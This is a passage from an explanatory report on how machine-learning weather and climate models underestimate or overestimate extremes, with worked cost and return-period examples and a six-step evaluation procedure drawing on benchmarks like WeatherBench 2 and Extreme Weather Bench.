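Suppose 20 days in 1,000 are dangerously hot. A sharp model forecasts 40 such days and gets 16 right. A smooth model forecasts 15 and gets 10 right. The table shows the total cost of precautions and damage for a user of each model, in units of the cost of one day's precautions.

| Forecast used | Precautions cost a tenth of the loss | Precautions cost half the loss |
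|---|---|---|
| None, and no precautions | 200 | 40 |
| Sharp model | 80 | 48 |
| Smooth model | 115 | 35 |

The sharp model is the better choice for any user whose cost-loss ratio is below 0.24. Above that, its false alarms cost more than its extra hits save, and at a ratio of 0.5 it is worse than having no forecast.

*Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026) compares ECMWF's physics-based HRES with its learned AIFS in cities exposed to natural hazards, and finds this pattern in real forecasts. In some southern European cities, HRES was worth more when precautions were cheap, because it caught more extremes, while AIFS was worth more when they were expensive, because it raised fewer false alarms. Messori and colleagues, summarising the journal version, add that the better model also depended on the place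 and on whether the forecast was for temperature or wind.

The study's *Reproducibility package for Assessing The Real-World Economic Value Of Weather Forecasts* (2026) describes five-day forecasts from March 2024 to March 2025, checked twice a day against ERA5. With about 735 readings per city, a threshold passed 1% of the time would give about seven cases, some of them probably from the same heatwave or storm. The ranking of models for any one city is therefore uncertain. ERA5 also tends to favour models trained on it, which makes HRES's advantage for cheap precautions more convincing.

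*From Forecast Skill to Forecast Value* (Olivetti et al., 2026) also relaxes the usual assumption that every mistake costs the same. Its method can add a penalty for several misses in a row, because the losses build up, and another for repeated false alarms, because users lose trust. Either penalty can change how the models rank. In the example above, if each miss did 50% more damage, the sharp model would be the better choice up to a ratio of 0.36. If users instead came to ignore three in ten of its warnings, its total cost when precautions are cheap would rise from 80 to 116, and it would lose its advantage.

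Part of the difference between the models comes from where the user sets the trigger. If the smooth model's peaks are 2 °C too low, acting when it forecasts 36 °C instead of 38 °C catches more of the hot days but also causes more false alarms.

Learned ensembles don't necessarily do worse on decisions about extremes. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared the IFS ensemble with ArchesWeatherGen for Europe in 2021, using hypothetical users who had to protect crops from frost or people from heat, with a range of temperature thresholds and costs. The two ensembles had similar CRPS values but led to different costs for users. Fifteen days ahead, ArchesWeatherGen cut costs by up to 15% for crops that only severe cold kills, but raised them by up to 11% for crops sensitive to mild cold. For heat ten days ahead, it cut costs by up to 9% at the highest thresholds.

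In this test, the learned ensemble did best further out in the tail. But Raeth and Ludwig checked each model against its own reference data. The forecasts were also averaged over cells up to about 170 km wide, which removes most local extremes.

They also measured the gap between the costs a forecast implies and the costs that follow. In the flood example, a forecast of 8% implies an average loss of €8,000, while the true average is €15,000. An insurer or relief agency that set aside money based on the forecast would be €7,000 short on average. For heat, this gap was up to 18% smaller with ArchesWeatherGen than with the IFS ensemble.

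### From a return level to a drain

A designer usually chooses a return period first, and then needs the rainfall or temperature that goes with it. The chance of exceeding a true 100-year level at least once in 50 years is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5%

If the model put the level too low, and its true return period is 50 years, the chance is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 63.6%

A small error in the level is enough for this to happen. In the earlier example, daily rain passes 100 mm once in ten years, and the 100-year level is between 141 and 152 mm, depending on the shape of the tail. If a model puts that level 10% too low, rain will exceed the design level about once in 43 to 54 years instead of once in 100.

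The same happens with heat. In the town whose 100-year temperature is 39.7 °C, a model that runs 1 °C too cold gives 38.7 °C, which the town actually exceeds about once in 30 years. A power grid built for 38.7 °C has roughly an 82% chance of facing a hotter day within 50 years, when its lines can carry less current and people are running their air conditioners. Engineers' safety margins may absorb an error of this size, but they are then no longer available for the problems they were meant to cover.

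Many design tables are also biased, because they are based on past rainfall records and assume a stable climate. Suppose the 100-year daily rainfall used to be 146 mm and warming raises all amounts by 18.5%, as in the New Zealand downscaling test. Suppose also that the learned model predicts a rise of 5%, which is in the usual range for downscaling models trained only on the past. The table in this section shows how each design would perform over 50 years in the warmer climate.

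| Source of the design value | Design rainfall | True return period | Chance of exceeding it in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old table, no warming | 146 mm | 32 years | 80% |
| Learned model, 5% rise | 153 mm | 44 years | 69% |
| Correct value, 18.5% rise | 173 mm | 100 years | 39.5% |

If the town sized its drain from the learned projection, the drain would be too small, but still better than one sized from the old table. The projection has this advantage only if the model gets the present climate right. An emulator that produces too little heavy rain in today's climate could do worse than the table.

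### Who uses learned models now

Weather services are the best-documented users. ECMWF has run the AIFS operationally since February 2025. In *Newsletter No 187* (2026), ECMWF announced a second version, introduced alongside a new version of the physics-based IFS, and described learned models as an increasingly integral part of its system. In November 2026, it presented real-time forecasts from AI-DOP, a learned system that works directly from observations and doesn't need an analysis to start from, as a demonstration that is not yet part of the routine forecast.

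The US weather agency NOAA has run a learned global model alongside its physics-based one since December 2025, but it is still investing in physics-based models. In late 2026, it announced the debut of its Rapid Refresh Forecast System, a physics-based model for local storms, which it presented as a way to protect life and property with earlier and more accurate forecasts.

Hurricane forecasters have also taken up learned models. *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), from the Florida television station WPLG Local 10, calls the 2025 season the models' "coming-of-age story". Google DeepMind reports in *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) that its cyclone forecasts can give an extra day of warning and that it is releasing the model for others to use. China has unveiled two learned models for extreme weather that use data from its Fengyun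 satellites, according to China Daily's *AI models for extreme weather forecasts built* (2026), but the announcement is not evidence that anyone uses them to issue warnings.

Some machine-learning forecasts reach the public directly. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext 3* describes a model that produces forecasts every hour for Google's Search, Maps and Gemini. When a weather service issues a warning, a meteorologist has normally compared several models and can correct for their known faults, but someone checking the temperature on a phone before a long hike usually has no such help.

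Much less is documented about insurers, climate-risk firms, and dam and flood authorities. Insurers and risk firms seldom publish the models behind their prices and risk scores, so the lack of documents doesn't show that they avoid learned models. Using emulators for dams is still a proposal. Paciorek and Cooley tested the statistics for estimating probable maximum precipitation with emulators but did not set a design value for any dam. More generally, Schmidt and colleagues observe that many emulators are not used in decision-making, partly because developers and users have no shared way to judge whether an emulator suits a given task.

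### No harm on record so far

Nobody appears to have traced actual harm to a learned model's underestimate of an extreme. So far, researchers infer the danger from forecast errors. Erich Fischer told Tandon that accurate forecasts matter most before possible records, because they trigger the early warnings that limit the damage. Martin Schultz of the University of Cologne, who was not involved in the study of records, said in the same article that the study's results justify keeping physics-based models in operation despite the enormous computing power they need.

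The absence of recorded harm is only weak reassurance. Weather services run both kinds of model, so a physics-based forecast can make up for a learned one that is too low. Few people have used emulators for design, and a drain built too small this year may not flood for decades. When it does, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was a design error or bad luck, since even a drain correctly designed for the 100-year storm has a 39.5% chance of flooding at least once in 50 years.

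Harm from forecasts is also hard to measure. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) points out that a fall in harvests after farmers receive a forecast doesn't show whether the forecast helped them manage risk. A farmer who expects a dry year may plant a hardier crop that yields less, and be right to do so even if the rains turn out well.

### What it costs to overestimate

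Developers could reduce missed extremes by making every forecast more extreme, but the extra false alarms would also harm users. Ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2 predicted winds far beyond the old record about five times as often as they occurred. If the excess were the same in every forecast, the site owner in the first example would act when the true chance was only 2%, spending €10,000 to avoid an average loss of €2,000. Repeated false alarms also make people less likely to respond to the next warning, which may be correct.

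For buildings and pipes, the cost of overestimating depends on whether the structure has been built yet. The capacity of a full pipe on a fixed slope grows with its diameter to the power of 8/3. If the flow rises in proportion to the rain, a new pipe needs to be only about 7% wider to carry 18.5% more water. The wider pipe adds little to the cost of a new street, because most of the money goes on digging. Replacing the pipe later means digging up the street again, so it makes sense to err on the high side in new construction.

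For an existing dam, an overestimate can be very expensive, because the owner may have to rebuild the spillway, which releases excess water. If the dam was already safe enough, that money is no longer available to fix an unsafe one. Learned emulators could also contribute to this error if engineers fit the usual curve to the yearly maxima of a long simulation.

### When the alternative is no better

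A biased learned model is a bad choice only if something better is available. In the 2022 test, the physics-based IFS ensemble forecast only about two-thirds as many heat records as occurred. If that shortfall applied equally to all its probabilities, a user who should act on a 10% chance would not act until the true chance reached nearly 15%. WeatherNext 2, a learned ensemble, forecast heat records at almost the right frequency in the same test, so switching to it would have improved this user's decisions. For peak winds in storms, and for heavy rain in single forecasts, the physics-based model is more often the safer choice.

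In many poorer countries, the alternative to a learned model is a coarse physics-based forecast, as described for Africa in the section on rain. A weather service there could run its own learned ensemble or use machine learning to improve an existing forecast. Physics-based models simulate thunderstorms poorly in East Africa. Messori and colleagues describe a neural network that turned ECMWF's single rain forecast for the region into a better ensemble.

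Some farmers act on forecasts. Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) reviews trials of how farmers respond to them. In one trial, farmers who had expected a longer monsoon season than was forecast adjusted their plans towards the forecast. In Colombia, text messages with weather forecasts and prices cut labour costs by more than $103 per farmer, although that estimate is imprecise. Similar messages in the Indian state of Maharashtra did not change farmers' behaviour.

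The monsoon study argues that such farmers need probabilities. A farmer with savings and one in debt should respond differently to a 20% chance of a late monsoon, and neither a single forecast date nor general advice can serve both. The study also warns that some farmers rely on a forecast alone instead of combining it with what they already know, and that they benefit only if the forecast is better than their own expectations. If a model gives a disastrous season a much lower probability than local experience suggests, these farmers could be worse off for trusting it.

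## How to find tail bias before a model is used

Weather services, water companies and engineering firms can find much of a model's tail bias before anyone relies on its output. This takes several tests, because a model can do well on ordinary weather, on past extremes or at single places and still fail on the events its user cares about. The six steps below apply to forecasts, long simulations and local projections, although step 5 matters much less for a forecast for next week than for a projection for 2080.

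| Step | Input | Calculation | Warning sign | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | The decision that depends on the model | Write down the variable, place, area, duration and return period | The model lacks the variable, or its grid cells are far larger than the area | Whether the model is accurate |
| 2. Compare with measurements | Records from independent stations or gauges | Quantiles and return levels from both, with uncertainty ranges | A gap that widens as events get rarer | Anything much rarer than the records cover |
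| 3. Score by rarity | Forecasts for every day of a test period, and thresholds from earlier years | Tail scores and forecast-to-observed ratios at several thresholds | A ratio that moves away from one as the threshold rises | Whether another year would give the same result |
| 4. Hold out data | Events, regions and recent years absent from all training | The same scores on held-out and familiar cases | Much worse scores on held-out cases, or a cold bias in recent years | Behaviour in a climate unlike the held-out one |
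| 5. Warm the climate | A physics-based simulation of past and future | The change in return levels, in the model and the simulation | The model recovers only part of the change | Whether the simulation is right |
| 6. Check joint behaviour | Whole maps and sequences of days | Return levels for long spells, wide areas and combined hazards | Correct single values but too few combinations | Combinations that nobody thought to check |

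### From a decision to a testable claim

The claim that a model underestimates extremes can be tested only if it specifies the area, duration and rarity of the events. For example, a town planning a drain may need the daily rainfall that its 200 km² catchment exceeds once in 50 years. An emulator with cells 100 km wide averages rain over 10,000 km², 50 times the size of the catchment, so its peaks will be too low for this purpose even if it is otherwise accurate. If the drain can fill within an hour, daily totals are also unsuitable.

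Messori and colleagues recommend comparing the models with measurements that are independent of every model in the test, such as station data. Switching from ERA5 to the HRES analysis may not be enough, because the two can share errors. Van Velthoven and colleagues give the example of false patterns in surface temperature.

A simple method is to sort the model's values and the station's values from lowest to highest and plot one against the other. A constant gap of 1 °C may only mean that the station is lower than the land around it, and is easy to correct. A gap that grows from 1 °C on ordinary days to 3 °C on the hottest days is a sign of tail bias. For rain, the evaluator should first average several gauges across the catchment, because peaks at a single gauge are higher than peaks in the area's average.

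Return levels need uncertainty ranges, which can be very wide. Paciorek and Cooley give the example of a 200 mm rainfall estimate that has a range of 140 to 260 mm even with 10,560 simulated years. In the earlier example, where the 1,000-year level is 192 mm and the tail is neither heavy nor bounded, a range of 30% either way runs from rain that comes about once in 55 years to rain that comes about once in 18,000 years.

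### How many events a 1-in-50-year claim needs

Suppose a model puts the town's 50-year rainfall at 132 mm when the true level is 146 mm. The model is only about 10% too low, but rain above 132 mm really comes once in 25 years. A gauge with 50 years of data would have a 13% chance of recording no rain above 132 mm, compared with 36% if the model were right, so it is hard to detect the error from one gauge.

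In 450 independent years, rain should exceed 132 mm about nine times if the model is right and 18 times if it is wrong. An evaluator could reject the model if this happened 15 or more times. This rule would wrongly reject a correct model about 4% of the time and catch the faulty one about 79% of the time. The table shows how many independent years a test of about the same strength needs for errors of different sizes.

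| True frequency, compared with the claim | Events expected if the claim is right | Independent years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.4 | 70 |
| 2 times | 9 | 450 |
| 1.5 times | 30 | 1,500 |

Fitting an extreme-value curve can reduce the number of years needed, because the fit also uses values that are less extreme, but the estimate then depends on the assumed shape of the tail. According to the National Academies' report, which Paciorek and Cooley cite, the fit may need about 1,000 values above the threshold even if the tail isn't very heavy.

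Pooling neighbouring grid cells adds much less data than it seems to, because one storm or heatwave covers many cells at once. If *n* cells all have the same correlation ρ between their extreme events, they are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent cells. With 100 cells and a correlation of 0.3, this is about 3.3, and adding more cells hardly raises it. Fifty years of data from 100 such cells look like 5,000 years, but they are worth only about 160. A correct 50-year level would produce 100 exceedances on average. If the cells were independent, the number would typically vary by about 10 either way, but with this correlation it varies by about 55. An evaluator who ignored the correlation would often reject good models and sometimes accept bad ones.

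One way to deal with this is to count weather events instead of cells, treating exceedances close together in space and time as one event. Pooling data from distant places also helps, as long as the evaluator still reports each region separately, so that too many extremes in one region don't hide a shortage in another. Paciorek and Cooley fitted each cell separately and treated the days within a year as independent, which they say could make their uncertainty estimates too small.

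A third method is the block bootstrap, which Wessel and colleagues used. It recalculates the scores many times from randomly chosen blocks of consecutive days, so that each heatwave mostly stays in one piece. For WeatherNext 2's 24% lead in Brier score on record heat, it gave a 90% range of 23–26%. That range is narrow because all the blocks come from 2022, so it omits differences between years.

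### Thresholds fixed in advance

Wessel and colleagues set their thresholds from past ERA5 data and reported results from the 90th percentile up to records. The IFS ensemble's forecast-to-observed ratio fell from 0.88 at the 90th percentile to 0.68 for records, while the statistically corrected version's ratio rose from 1.12 to 1.39. WeatherNext 2's ratio stayed close to one throughout. An evaluator who checked only the 90th percentile would have found all three acceptable.

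Checking many thresholds can also produce significant results by chance. Wessel and colleagues ran 420 comparisons with the IFS ensemble, and at the usual 5% level about 21 would look significant even if the models were equally good. All 420 remained significant after they corrected for this. But the comparisons all used the weather of the same year, so they are far from 420 separate pieces of evidence.

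Van Velthoven and colleagues recommend that evaluators state separately which dataset they use to define the record, to determine whether an event happened and to measure the error. ERA5 and the HRES analysis, for example, often differ on which records were broken.

### Holding out events, regions and years

Holding out random days is a weak test because the network may have trained on almost the same weather. For example, the Wednesday of a heatwave might be in the test data while Tuesday and Thursday are in the training data. The evaluator should keep the whole event and, if possible, similar events in the same region out of the training data, as Sun and colleagues did with tropical cyclones.

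That requires retraining the model, which outsiders can rarely do. An evaluator of a finished model can use only dates after its training and any fine-tuning ended. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) chose 2024 for its international comparison of forecasts because many models had trained on data up to 2022 and fine-tuned on later data. Recent years are also the best available test of whether forecasts drift towards the cooler climate of the past, but a few years can't test a claim about 1-in-50-year events at any one place.

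### A simulation as the truth

To test a claim about a warmer climate, the evaluator can use a physics-based simulation in place of the real world, as in the downscaling tests. This also eases the sampling problem, because nine simulations of the same 50 years provide 450 years of data. The model under test should train only on the simulation's past. The evaluator then compares the model's change in the 50-year level with the simulation's.

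The simulation should also come from a different climate model than the one that produced the original training data. Otherwise a good result may show only that the learned model reproduces the climate model it was trained on. Repeating the test with several climate models shows how much the result depends on which one is used.

### Training on winter and testing on summer

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues propose a test that uses data from the present climate. Winter and summer differ a great deal, but the same laws of physics apply in both. A network that has learned general relationships should therefore lose little accuracy when it trains on one season and predicts the other. The idea comes from climate science, where researchers use the seasons to judge climate models. For example, they measure how much less sunlight the ground reflects as snow melts in spring to help estimate how strongly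 snow loss will add to long-term warming.

Summer may simply be harder to predict than winter, so a larger error in summer proves nothing by itself. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues therefore calculate an error ratio:

error ratio = summer error after training on winter / summer error after training on summer

If the network's error is 3 mm after training on winter and 2 mm after training on summer, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of one means the change of season did not increase the error.

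The researchers trained up to 200 small networks with different sizes and settings to find out whether the seasonal test predicts performance under climate change. Each network estimated a month's rain at one place from the temperature, the water vapour overhead and the height of the 500 hPa pressure level, all from ERA5. The researchers trained each network twice, once on the cool season of 1979–2025 to predict the warm season, and once on all months of 1979–1988 to predict 2019–2025. They left out networks that failed to train properly.

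In three of the four latitude bands, the networks with smaller errors in the seasonal test also tended to have smaller errors in 2019–2025. In the fourth, the seasonal test was unreliable. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues found that this happens where climate change has affected all the networks about equally, so the differences between them are mostly noise. An evaluator can check for this beforehand by dividing each network's error on the later years by its training error. If the result is nearly the same for every network, the seasonal ranking is of little use in that band.

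The paper's main text gives the cooler season as the training season, but an appendix table lists the warmer or wetter one for three of the four bands. The experiments included both directions. For heat, only training on the cool season and testing on the warm one resembles what a model will face in a warming climate.

They then tested networks for hybrid climate models, in which a network replaces the formulas for small-scale processes such as clouds and thunderstorms. They trained seven designs, including the five best entries in a public competition, on each combination of four regions and four seasons, with three random starts each. Each of the 336 networks then predicted the three seasons it had not trained on. For every design and in every region, the error ratio generally rose as the test season became less like the training season. The correlation was moderate, between 0.34 and 0.54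 depending on the design, so the size of the shift explains only part of the increase.

However, networks trained on autumn data sometimes predicted summer changes in cloud water better than networks trained on summer data. The autumn data covered nearly the whole range of summer values, which suggests that varied training data can matter more than data from the season being predicted.

A model with a good error ratio can still be inaccurate. For radiation at the ground, a simple set of physical formulas with 38 adjustable numbers lost the least accuracy between seasons but was the least accurate in the season it was tuned on. Separate networks for clear and cloudy skies kept more of their accuracy than ordinary networks did, but one ordinary network was still more accurate than these sturdier models in every season. An evaluator should therefore check both the error and the ratio.

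The seasonal test is still only indirect evidence about extremes. The comparison with climate change used monthly rain and typical errors, so it provides little information about cloudbursts. An evaluator could instead count how often a network trained on winter predicts the hottest 1% of summer days, but Stanley-Clamp and colleagues did not test whether that count predicts tail bias in a later climate.

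The test also requires retraining, which took at most about an hour and a half for each hybrid network, but the original training of GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 chips. The test would also be easier for a global model, because December to February is summer in the Southern Hemisphere, so the evaluator would have to restrict the training data to one band of latitudes, as Stanley-Clamp and colleagues did.

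### Heat with humidity, and rain over an area

A model can have the right number of very hot days and of very humid days but too few days that are both. Suppose each kind makes up 1% of days. If heat and humidity are unrelated in the model, a day that is both occurs about once every 27 years. If a fifth of the very hot days in the real climate are also very humid, such a day occurs about once every 16 months.

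A model can get the frequency of long spells wrong in the same way. Suppose 1% of days are hot, and half of all hot days are followed by another. The chance that three given consecutive days are all hot is then 0.25%. If only 30% of hot days are followed by another in the model, the chance is 0.09%, so three-day hot spells are nearly three times too rare even though the model has the right number of hot days. ACE2's weak memory of dry soil could cause this kind of error.

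Messori and colleagues describe two cases in which results for single variables were misleading. In the humid heatwave of 2023 in South Asia, learned models underestimated the highest danger levels over Bangladesh, and none predicted humidity near the ground directly. For atmospheric rivers, learned models had smaller errors than physics-based ones in moisture flow at individual grid points, but their rivers were too small, too weak and too smooth. HRES, a physics-based model, was better at producing rivers that detection software recognised, although much of that software was designed for physics-based models.

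*ExtremePhysBench* (2026) is a benchmark that measures whether forecast variables keep their physical relationships to one another. It contains 820 events from 2022 to 2025: 314 heatwaves, 106 cold spells, 275 spells of heavy rain and 125 tropical cyclones. It defines heatwaves using an index that combines temperature with humidity, wind and radiation, and each must last at least three days. The events were chosen without reference to the forecasts being tested.

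In a long simulation, an evaluator can easily calculate area totals by adding up the rain over a catchment in each simulated storm. But the totals are reliable only if the simulated storm patterns are realistic. Paciorek and Cooley suggest checking whether the weather behind the most extreme simulated events is plausible. A good place to start would be southern Nevada, where their own run gave surprisingly high 100,000-year rainfall.

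### Shared benchmarks and archives

WeatherBench 2 is the most widely used collection of forecasts for comparing learned and physics-based models. It covers 1 to 14 days ahead on common grids and includes the data for checking the forecasts. Biegert and colleagues and Van Velthoven and colleagues both used it. Its standard scores are averages over the globe, so evaluators have to add their own tests of extremes.

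Documentation is a weak point. Van Velthoven and colleagues cite an online comment to establish which data WeatherNext 2's archived forecasts started from. Stephan Rasp, the lead author of WeatherBench 2, posted it in August 2026 on the web page for WeatherBenchX, Google's newer evaluation code.

Extreme Weather Bench, by McGovern and colleagues, covers heatwaves, freezes, severe thunderstorm outbreaks, atmospheric rivers and tropical cyclones from 2020 to 2024. It scores forecasts on what users need to know. For a heatwave, for example, it measures the error in the highest temperature and in the warmest night, and allows the peak to be up to a day early or late.

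The learned models generally located thunderstorm outbreaks better than HRES, but they also predicted too much risk on days with only a few storms. Testing them only on outbreaks would not have shown this overprediction.

The benchmark has limits as a test of the tail. A heatwave qualifies after three days above the 85th percentile, which isn't rare. The developers also found many events through news reports and lists of disasters, so the selection is skewed towards events that caused damage. The quiet periods for temperature are at least five days long and stay between the 16th and 84th percentiles. They therefore leave out days that were hot but not extreme, when a model that exaggerates is most likely to raise a false alarm. The first release scores only single forecasts, although the developers plan to add ensembles.

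The World Meteorological Organization supports the project that McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues describe. By July 2026 it had collected 42 sets of forecasts from 11 institutions, covering learned, physics-based and hybrid models. Each set contains 122 ten-day forecasts for 2024, starting three days apart so that they are largely independent. In one part of the project all the models start from ECMWF's analysis, and in another each centre uses its own. The archive also includes analyses from five centres, so researchers can score a model against data from other systems as well as its own.

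With 122 forecasts, the weather passes a 1% threshold only about once per place at each lead time. The organisers therefore added daily forecasts for tropical cyclones. They left out ensembles because the files would be too large at this resolution. The archive already takes up 31 terabytes, and 50 members per model would bring it to well over 1,000. They plan instead to add learned and hybrid models to TIGGE, an existing international archive of ensemble forecasts.

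Researchers need an ensemble's individual members to study its tail. If an archive kept only the average and spread, they would have to assume a shape for the distribution, and that assumption would determine the probability they calculated for a record-breaking event. Van Velthoven and colleagues had to choose their models partly by whether forecasts or working code were available. They call for open archives of every member, with clear documentation of the training years and starting data.

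The closest equivalents for climate emulators and downscaling are the AIMIP comparison and the CORDEX benchmark described earlier, but neither can show how often a 1-in-1,000-year event should occur.

### Hybrids as a safeguard

Hybrid forecasts still use a physics-based model. The most common method in the international project is spectral nudging, which pulls the model's large-scale wind and temperature towards a learned forecast as the model runs. The physics-based model calculates the smaller features itself. The learned forecast improves the position of weather systems, and the physical equations produce sharp local peaks.

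Messori and colleagues report that nudging Canada's model towards GraphCast improved its forecasts without losing fine detail. A similar combination in China kept the physics-based model's skill with the intensity of rain and cyclones and gained FuXi's skill with cyclone tracks.

Other hybrids use machine learning to correct finished forecasts. Messori and colleagues describe a system that corrected forecasts made several weeks ahead by both ECMWF's physics-based model and the AIFS. The system came first for every variable and lead time in ECMWF's 2025 real-time competition, ahead of six weather centres.

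Hybrids need the tests above too. If the learned forecast misses the high-pressure system that causes a heatwave, nudging will pull the physics-based model towards the same mistake. A correction fitted to past errors can also fail on record-breaking events, and the corrected IFS ensemble forecast too many of them. Messori and colleagues warn that hybrids may do worse in extreme or unusual conditions despite their good average results.

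### Running both kinds of model

Weather services can also keep a separate physics-based forecast alongside the learned one. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues point out that learned models can't yet replace physics-based ones directly, because they produce only some of the variables services need. A large disagreement between the two also gives forecasters a reason to look more closely before they rule out an extreme.

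Running a physics-based model alongside a learned one gives more protection if the two miss different dangerous days. Suppose the learned model misses 20% of these days and the physics-based model misses 40%. Both would miss 8% of the days if their misses were independent, and 20% if the physics-based model missed every day that the learned one did. The true figure is probably in between, because the two usually start from the same analysis and share its errors.

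Weighting each model by its past performance for a hazard is better than issuing a warning whenever either model predicts an extreme, which would include the false alarms of both. Over the South China Sea, for example, Pangu-Weather underestimated strong low-level winds and ECMWF's model overestimated them, and a combination of the two made use of these opposite errors. Services should set the weights from past forecasts and test the combined forecast on different years, as they would for a single model.
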